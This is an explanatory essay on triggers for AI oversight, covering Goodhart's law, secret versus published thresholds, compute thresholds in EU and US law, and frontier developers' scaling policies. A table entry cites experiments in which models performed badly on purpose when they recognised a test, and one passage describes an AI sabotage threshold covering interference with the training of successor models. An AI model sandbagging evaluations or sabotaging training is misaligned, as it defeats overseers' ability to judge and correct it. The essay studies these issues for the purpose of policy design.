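A capability trigger for AI is more like the Spanish line than the Italian one. Tax cheats want to report low numbers, and in Italy low numbers attracted attention. A developer that wants to avoid attention also prefers to report a low number, but a capability trigger draws attention to high ones. If the trigger is 80 and the developer does its own testing, it may report a score of 79, or even 40, for a model that could score 90, and nobody will check.

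An Italian-style trigger would instead compare each model's score with a prediction, perhaps based on its training compute, and prompt a closer look at any model that scores well below it. It would catch careless testing as well as deliberate concealment. It would also flag some models that really are weak for their size, but an examination could clear those.

### Goodhart's law when the penalty is attention

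This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials put pressure on it to control something. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart's version is more useful for triggers because it makes the collapse depend on pressure.

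*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways the pattern can fail, two of which don't require cheating. If a supervisor picks out the highest scores on a noisy test, some will be high by luck, and a pattern that holds for ordinary models may not hold for extreme ones. Keeping the trigger secret doesn't help with either problem. Publication matters when firms can change the indicator without changing the risk behind it, especially when they do so to exploit the rule.

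Crossing a pure trigger brings no penalty except the supervisor's attention, so a developer's incentive to game its score depends on how much an examination would cost it. Suppose a developer must spend $1 million to lower its score by one point. If an examination costs $5 million, only developers within 5 points above the line gain by moving below it. If the examination could delay a launch and cost $50 million, developers up to 50 points above the line gain too. A supervisor can therefore make gaming less worthwhile by keeping examinations short and cheap for firms that turn out to be safe.

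Some firms also have more to lose from an examination than others. A developer with a harmless model expects to waste a few weeks, while a developer with something to hide may lose the whole launch, so it has more reason to stay below the trigger. Once the trigger is public, models just below it are therefore probably more dangerous than their scores suggest, and a supervisor that samples models below the trigger should start with those.

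Bunching does no harm if the firm has changed what the supervisor cares about. A bank that raises more capital to stay clear of a trigger is safer. Similarly, a developer that removes training data about dangerous viruses to keep a model below a biology threshold makes the model safer, provided the removal works.

### Banks that stop at $10 billion

The best-known example of bunching in banking is around the size thresholds in the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and the law caps the fees they earn on debit cards. In *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) compared banks near the thresholds with other banks, before and after the Act passed. They found that banks just below a threshold slowed their growth.

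*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimates what the rules cost banks from the number of banks just below the size threshold. A bank that limits its growth to stay below it gives up profit, so a larger cluster implies that banks find the rules more expensive. The estimated cost is substantial, but well below what banks had claimed.

A bank with $9.9 billion of assets is about as risky as one with $10.1 billion, so this bunching probably does little harm to safety, though customers may lose if banks lend less. It is also weak evidence about pure triggers, because a bank may stay under $10 billion to protect its card income even if it doesn't mind the examiners.

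### Should the supervisor publish the line?

A published trigger lets firms prepare and object if officials apply it wrongly. It also lets outsiders check whether the supervisor treats firms alike. A secret trigger is harder to game, but officials can use it to favour a company without anyone noticing.

Supervisors differ on whether to publish their triggers. The UK pensions regulator has tried both publishing and withholding them, while American insurance commissioners leave the figures behind an insurer's capital ratio public but forbid insurers to advertise the ratio. Di Gregorio and Paradisi report that tax authorities generally keep their audit rules secret, though Australia, Greece and Mexico have revealed some of theirs.

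Firms that often deal with the supervisor can also gradually infer a secret threshold. Suppose a developer has submitted three models, which scored 55, 62 and 70 on a public test similar to the secret one. If the supervisor flagged the last two but not the first, the threshold is probably between 55 and 62. A new company has no such history, so only the largest developers may end up knowing the threshold.

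### The American trigger for cyber capabilities

The US government chose secrecy. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and other officials.

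Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, but the public may get the model after the partners.

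The order expressly does not authorise the creation of a mandatory licence or approval requirement. On paper, the threshold is close to a pure trigger, because a covered model is examined more closely but faces no fixed consequence.

In practice, developers may feel they have less choice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that distrusts the administration, recounts how the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

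Both events happened before the framework was ready, so they don't show how officials use it. But after seeing them, a developer could reasonably expect an examination to block a launch. It would then have a far stronger incentive to stay below the threshold than the order's wording implies.

The White House met its 1 August deadline, an official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). But officials planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials showed companies the final version at a meeting in early August but wouldn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory. Industry sources still didn't know how to define a covered model, and one described the government's definition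 as "you know what I mean".

### For and against keeping it classified

De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will review its model. She adds that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand. She wants written reasons, a right of appeal and a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power.

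Companies outside the meetings have a further complaint, because they might have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the terms, as Semafor pointed out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and a coalition from left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

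The order gives no reason for classifying the tests, but some reasons are easy to guess. A realistic cyber test may contain a working attack. A full list of tests would help foreign intelligence services see which attacks the US government worries about and which it has overlooked. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, on purpose or by accident, and high scores would then be weaker evidence of real ability. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should be classified.

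These are strong reasons to hide the test questions. They are weaker reasons to hide the threshold, and they hardly apply to the length of a review or the route for an appeal, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing an appeal deadline.

Official testing has also become less visible outside the framework. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore have few official results to help them judge whether the secret threshold is sensible.

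The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. By then the White House had signed a separate voluntary accord with six companies, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of commitments to risk reviews, audits and outside evaluation. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for some of these commitments, including hiring an external auditor by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but the dates don't settle which models the June order covers.

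### Between publishing and hiding

De Mooy proposes a public screen followed by classified tests. American export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key length or computer performance at which its rules applied, and kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, developers would know from a public measure of computing or capability whether to expect a review, and the supervisor would use the secret tests to help decide the result. A developer could still aim to stay below the public threshold, so the supervisor would need some way to examine models below it too.

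Random checks are one way, and they can also reduce the number of examinations. Suppose 50 of 100 taxpayers earn $70,000 and 50 earn $30,000, with the same tax and fine as before. A cheat who is caught loses half of what an uncaught cheat gains, so the authority has to catch two-thirds of cheats before cheating stops being profitable.

| Audit rule | Audits needed to stop the cheating |
| --- | --- |
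| Pick from all returns at random | About 67 |
| Audit everyone who reports less than $70,000 | 50 |
| Audit two-thirds of those who report $30,000, and everyone who reports another amount below $70,000 | About 33 |

The last rule combines a line with random selection. In *The Tax Compliance*, Kim Border and Joel Sobel find more generally that the chance of an audit should fall steadily as reported income rises. Their ideal system also pays a rebate to people who are found to have told the truth, though Border doubted that lawmakers would ever agree to it. An AI supervisor could similarly pay for the examination when a model proves harmless, which would give honest developers less reason to avoid the trigger.

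Random checks also show whether the indicator still works. In the 1980s the US Internal Revenue Service randomly audited about 50,000 tax returns every two or three years. It used the results to build a secret formula for choosing which other returns to audit.

A supervisor can also use several indicators. Suppose each of three indicators catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 20% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If any one of them is enough to prompt an examination, the supervisor catches 99% of dangerous models but also flags 49% of harmless ones. If two are required, it catches 90% and flags 10%. A developer whose model would trip all three then has to lower two scores to avoid an examination. In practice the errors would overlap, since weak testing can lower every score at once, so the improvement would be smaller.

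Lines can move as well. Mehta would base most controls on recent averages, taken over weeks to a few quarters, so that a developer gains little from being just under a line on one day. Moving the line doesn't help much if developers know in advance where it will go. Italian firms learned their lines too late to rearrange their business around them.

### What AI developers could do about a known line

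AI developers have several possible ways to stay below a published trigger, but the evidence that they use them is thin.

| Response | How it could work | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing of tests | Test an early version and add abilities afterwards | Conjecture |
| Division of training | Split one large training run into parts that each fall below a compute threshold | De Mooy says developers could do this but gives no example |
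| Choice of benchmark | Report the test, tools or scoring rule that gives the lowest result | Results do vary this much; deliberate choice of a low one to avoid scrutiny is conjecture |
| A model that hides its ability | The model does badly on purpose when it recognises a test | Mehta cites experiments in which models did this; none of them shows a developer arranging it |

Developers could also time their releases around the American order. The 30 days of government access come before a release to trusted partners, so a developer that used a powerful model only internally might not have to offer access for months.

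So far, developers have mostly had a reason to report high scores, because high scores attract customers. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for example, quoted the higher of the model's two puzzle-test scores. A supervisor can therefore compare the scores a developer advertises with those in its safety report, where the developer would struggle to explain much lower results. This check works less well for cyberattack and biological weapons capabilities, which companies have less reason to advertise.

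Statistics won't reveal much either. Di Gregorio and Paradisi could look for bunching in millions of files, but only a few companies build frontier models, and each releases a handful a year. While the American threshold stays secret, outsiders can't even count the models just below it.

Louis Wilde, who helped develop the audit model, concluded that the tax authority would do better to remove opportunities to cheat than to fine-tune its audits. Few employees lie about their wages, for example, because their employers also report those wages. The American order similarly has the government run its own tests, so the developer can't choose the benchmark. The developer can still choose which version of the model to hand over, and when.

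## How well does training compute work as a trigger?

Training compute is harder to disguise than a test score, because a developer can choose which version of a model it submits for testing but can't train a large model without a very large number of chips. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States made compute their first trigger for general-purpose AI.

### Estimating the number of operations

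For most language models, a simple formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

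6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

A second way to estimate training compute is to count the chips and the weeks they run. An A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week at its rated speed, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reached 40% of the rated speed, training Llama would take about 500,000 chip-weeks, or 25,000 chips for 20 weeks. A cloud company that rents out the chips could make this estimate from its own records, without seeing the model.

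The European Commission accepts either method and allows a 30% margin of error, as Braun (2025) notes in *European Commission Issues Guidelines For Providers Of General-Purpose AI Models*. An error of that size would put Llama between 2.7 and 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still well over the EU threshold. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was proportionally much wider, with an upper end more than six times the lower end.

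Deciding which computation to count is harder than measuring it. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning, which adapts the model with further training, usually added about 1% to the total, and developers repeat it many times. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and any computation used to generate artificial training data. The broader count looks wiser now, because teaching a model to reason through problems can take a lot of extra training.

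Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) describes another difficulty, which arises in systems made of several models. Suppose a developer links three models so that each passes its output to the next, and each took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Each model is below the EU threshold, but their combined 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above it, even though the chain may be no more dangerous than its most capable model.

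### The EU's presumption

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law treats such a model as a systemic risk, so its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the developer expects to cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated. If it doesn't expect to cross the threshold, it has to keep tracking the total during training and afterwards.

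A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply evidence, such as test results or forecasts of them. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't rely on good safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and expects middling scores. In 2023, this much compute would have put the model close to the frontier. But the European Commission doesn't tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, and it considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold. As other models improve, the developer should find it easier to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, even if the threshold stays the same.

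The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The line therefore mainly determines who has to make the case. The developer of a model above it must show that the model is not among the most advanced, while the Commission must show that a model below it has capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced ones.

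The rules for modified models are looser. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore modify Llama using more compute than the EU's threshold for a new model and still not count as a provider.

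The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Amendments to the AI Act that year delayed other parts of the law but not the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure. Experts and EU governments had urged it to, but it had not committed to doing so by April, when Bertuzzi (2026) wrote *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

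### The American lines

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues describe President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, as the first real example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later.

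| Measure | Line | What crossing it sets off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models that use biological sequence data | The developer tells the government about its training plans, its security for the model and its safety-test results |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations costing more than $100 million | Nothing, since it never became law |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with a further test of $500 million in annual revenue | The developer publishes a report on the model and tells the state about serious incidents; above the revenue line it has further duties |
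| RAISE Act | The same compute and revenue tests, after amendments in 2026 | Similar duties of publication and incident reporting |

The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains how SB 53 combines its compute and revenue tests. Any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally every three months, unless it sets a different schedule.

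The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, but it takes effect slowly. Suppose a start-up earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027. It would become a large developer only in 2028, even if it trained one of the world's most capable models in early 2027. A laboratory with investor funding but no revenue would never become one.

Crossing California's compute threshold mainly produces documents, which are useful if someone reads them, but it doesn't require any official to examine the model. The federal government has replaced its public compute threshold with the classified threshold for cyber capabilities.

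### The case for compute as a first filter

AI developers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts text. Better prediction tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models can do more harm if misused. People also use them more widely and depend on them more, which makes their failures more harmful.

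The strongest argument for using training compute as a trigger is timing. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer has to reserve chips months ahead. A supervisor who hears about a training run at that stage can arrange testers, ask about security and find out what the developer intends to do with the model.

A high compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, because training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised chips. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold normally ends up with a weaker model, which is what the supervisor would want, whereas one that deliberately gets a low test score keeps its model just as capable.

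Both papers recommend using compute only to choose which models to examine. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions to start automatically when a model reaches the compute threshold, provided the supervisor can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

### The case against

A primer from the AI company Cohere argues that compute is a poor guide to capability and capability is a poor guide to risk. It is based on an essay by Sara Hooker, then the head of Cohere's research lab.

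Better data, better model designs and improvements after the main training run can all raise performance without a matching rise in compute. Cohere notes that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. A small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text, but Llama's 15 trillion training tokens imply only 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of the 3.8 × 10²⁴ implied by Falcon's roughly 3.5 trillion.

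Risk also depends on where people use a model. A model that searches a historical archive can do less damage than a similar one that summarises hospital notes. Cohere compares using compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage without asking whether the power goes to a refrigerator or a loose wire.

This is a good reason not to base a model's safeguards on its training compute. It is a weaker objection to using compute as a filter, because a hospital regulator can deal with the summaries however much compute was used to train the model. A frontier AI supervisor is mostly looking for abilities that would be dangerous in many settings, such as finding flaws in critical software.

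Cohere also expected developers to game the threshold. A developer could keep the share of biological data in its training set low to avoid the executive order's stricter threshold of 10²³ operations, or limit its compute and improve the model by other means. Heim and Koessler don't regard efficiency gains as circumvention, because the gains arrive gradually and everyone uses them. The developer's motive matters little to a supervisor if a dangerous model ends up below the threshold.

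In mid-2024 there was little evidence of how many highly capable models end up there, because few models were known to exceed the compute thresholds.

### Capable models below the line

Bommasani and colleagues' list of noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025 includes QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. With that much data, the formula gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for QwQ-32B, less than a third of the EU threshold. The model would have crossed the threshold only if its later training in reasoning had more than tripled that total.

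DeepSeek's R1 was also on the list. Its base model has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion of these are active for any one token, and the formula uses the smaller number. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The EU's presumption is supposed to cover models that match the most advanced, but it would probably not have covered two that well-informed people put in that group. A place on this list doesn't mean that a model was dangerous, and neither of the two was clearly the best of its time. The Commission could still have designated them if it had noticed them in time.

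Better training methods make such misses more likely every year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ line in December 2023. If the halving continued, then by December 2026 a developer could match a 10²⁵ model from that time with

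10²⁵ / 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is less than a twentieth of the threshold. Epoch's estimate was uncertain and based on models up to 2023, so the true factor could be quite different from 23.

### Computation that the line doesn't count

Reasoning models gain much of their ability from computation at the time of use, when they write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 100 times larger, and none of it counts as training compute.

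Caputo warned in early 2025 that laws with compute thresholds could become outdated just as new ways of improving models appeared. He cited reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large training runs, though he noted that others disagreed. Two models with the same training compute can now differ greatly in what they can do. Training compute still matters, though, because a model usually needs a strong base before extra reasoning helps much.

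Another gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's outputs. The smaller model can inherit much of the large model's ability. For example, a 400-billion-parameter model might write 5 trillion tokens of training text for a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the text | 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
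| Training the small model | 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |

Even if the developer counts the compute used to write the text, the small model's total is less than half the EU threshold. That total excludes the compute used to train the large model. If one company makes both models, the Commission might treat them as a single model, because it counts a developer's later work on a model as part of the same "lifecycle". That would be harder if a competitor made the small model.

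OpenAI's models suggest that a more capable model can take less training compute than a weaker one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released several months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI has published neither figure. Both models were very likely above the EU threshold, so that trigger would have covered both, but a threshold between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

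### Too many models above the line

More and more ordinary models pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although some capable ones stay below it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ but estimated that only a few, such as xAI's Grok 3, had passed 10²⁶. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold within months.

Llama 3.1 405B was among the leading openly available models when Meta released it in July 2024. A company that released an equivalent model today would be far behind the frontier but would still have to notify the Commission and either accept the duties or argue that they should not apply. An EU false alarm therefore takes more work than the brief examination in the earlier calculations, both for the company and for the Commission staff who have to read any arguments it makes.

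There seem to be no reliable public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't say how many are above 10²⁶. The formula requires a parameter count and a token count, and the companies publish neither. Supervisors have more information because the EU's notification rule obliges developers to give them the total. The public can check compute only when a company chooses to release the details, as Meta did with Llama.

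### Where should the line go next?

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but Heim and Koessler give cheaper computing as one reason to raise it, because falling prices bring more small developers under the rules.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models the supervisor wants to find. If it wants to find any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because developers reach that fixed level of ability with less compute every year. If it wants to find the most advanced models of the day, as the EU's definition implies, the threshold should rise with the frontier. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long.

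Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ would relieve the crowding for a while. Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in about 20 months, and the new threshold would then be as crowded as the old one was.

A threshold set relative to other models would adjust automatically as they advance. Cohere suggests focusing on models that score in the upper percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks. The one-year window in *Frontier AI Auditing* would work similarly. A supervisor could also set the threshold at, for example, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run reported to it.

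Relative lines keep the workload manageable but don't reflect how many models are dangerous. A supervisor that always examines the top 10% of 40 new models will examine four, whether none or all of the 40 are dangerous. Developers would also struggle to plan, because a competitor's secret training run could move the line. The supervisor could reduce this problem by announcing a new figure every six months.

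Adding a capability test would help most with the models that a compute trigger misses. Every developer above a much lower compute line, perhaps 10²⁴, could run a few inexpensive tests and report the results, and the supervisor would look more closely at any model with a high score. This rule would have covered both QwQ-32B and R1. But the supervisor would learn the scores only after training, and they would suffer from the same noise and weak elicitation as other test results. Heim and Koessler would also consider combining compute with the number of users to catch widely used models, but nobody knows that number before a release.

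### Following the company instead of the model

With all these repairs, a supervisor would still sort models one at a time. It could instead choose companies and look at everything they do. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, preferring a trigger based on a company's spending on AI research and development to one based on a single model's compute.

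A threshold based on research spending covers most of what a training-compute threshold misses. A company that shifts from larger training runs to reasoning, distillation or better algorithms still has to pay for researchers and experiments. Once its research spending exceeds the threshold, the supervisor doesn't need to determine whether GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5.

Some risks also come from how a company operates. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that a company can cause harm with a model it never releases, and that tests of a single model can miss weak security or poor management decisions. A company-level trigger would let a supervisor look at all of these together.

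A trigger based on AI research spending would miss cheap models from small companies. DeepSeek and other developers have shown that a capable model needn't be among the most expensive, and a group that distils someone else's model may spend very little. The trigger would also cover large companies whose AI research is harmless, such as a carmaker working on self-driving cars, unless the law excluded them. Companies and the supervisor would have to agree on which salaries and chips count as AI research.

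Revenue is easier to check than research spending but less closely tied to the danger. A company can earn a lot from harmless software, while a well-funded laboratory with no product can train a very capable model. SB 53 limits this problem by applying its revenue test only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

| Trigger | False alarms | Misses | When the supervisor can know |
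| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed compute line | Increase as computing gets cheaper | Increase as training methods improve | Before training |
| Compute line relative to the frontier | Fairly steady workload | Dangerous models that are no longer among the leaders | Before training, if the line is announced in advance |
| Compute line or a high test score | More than with compute alone | Fewer, if the tests are good | Before training for compute, afterwards for the score |
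| Company's research spending | Harmless research at large companies | Cheap models from small companies | Before the company plans a particular model |

Compute works best on timing, and its false alarms are tolerable if a developer can get a harmless model cleared quickly. The serious weakness is the models it misses, because their number grows even if the law stays the same, and a supervisor that relies on the threshold won't see them. It makes sense to keep compute for early notice and to use other triggers for models below the threshold.

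A spending trigger would suit the handful of companies that stay at the frontier, since a supervisor could get to know them between releases. A compute trigger would still be useful for newcomers. A start-up planning a 10²⁶ FLOP training run may have no revenue and only a short record of research spending, but it has to reserve the chips before it can begin.

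## What happened when AI companies could not tell whether a capability threshold had been crossed?

A supervisor can tell from training compute that a powerful model is coming, but someone still has to test the finished model and judge how dangerous it is. So far, developers have mostly done this themselves, under policies they also wrote. Since 2025, several leading models have come so close to a capability threshold that the companies testing them couldn't tell whether the models had crossed it.

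### What the companies have promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use them. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Another threshold is for AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, for example by interfering with the training of their successors.

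The last threshold, for automated research, is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because of automation. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so two years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

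OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model is High in cyber if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) in many hardened critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. One way to reach Critical in self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months, which is a much greater speed-up than Anthropic's doubling.

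| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the company assesses its models | In a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when a new model is significantly more capable or risky | Before it releases a frontier model, and for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier |
| Earlier warning line | None fixed in advance | A preset score on automated tests, which can lead to a deeper study by experts |
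| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| What crossing leads to | Planned safeguards, outside review in some cases, and a delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until the company has specified them |

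A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's decisions. Anthropic's chief executive must report his decisions to the company's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests largely on what competitors are doing.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below them. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets closer attention, because a later version might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If a model reaches a critical level, an internal governance body has to accept a written argument for its safety before general release.

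The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes something closer to a pure trigger. Besides a full risk assessment, signatories run lighter tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify themselves. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or an expansion of access to the model. Reaching one only means that a test is due, and the results help determine whether the developer has to do a fuller assessment.

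### Who has to prove what

Suppose a company's tests leave a 30% chance that its new model is past a threshold. The company will add safeguards if its rule is to add them unless it is 95% sure that the model has not crossed, but not if its rule is to wait until it is 95% sure that the model has.

The difference grows over several releases. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and the chances that successive models have crossed the threshold are 2%, 10%, 30%, 60%, 90% and 97%. A company that has to rule out the danger adds safeguards to the second model, while one that waits for proof of danger adds them to the sixth, eight months later.

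In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else apply the stronger safeguards. But the same revision dropped the tests that Anthropic had specified in advance, because the company thought they might miss new risks or be too cautious. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer between current models and the threshold, because the company thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The default became more cautious, but outsiders no longer had a number to check the company's decision against.

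### Claude Opus 4

The rule first mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Evaluators found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to *TIME*, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the higher level of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

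Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 even though it had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. The protections included filters that block dangerous requests, and security intended to keep sophisticated criminals, though not the most capable states, from stealing the model. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, stayed at the lower level of protection.

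*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) recounts that Anthropic began putting the safeguards in place when its most recent model did not yet need them. Because of this preparation, when the company could not tell whether a later model had crossed the threshold, it could add the safeguards and still release the model.

The forum post argued that Anthropic was nevertheless retreating. On 14 May, shortly before the launch, the company had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to it. This argument is reasonable, but the company made it just before the standard first applied to a model.

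### "Treated as" High

OpenAI took a similar approach two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated the agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It had outlined its preparations the month before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that the company "treated as" High in that field.

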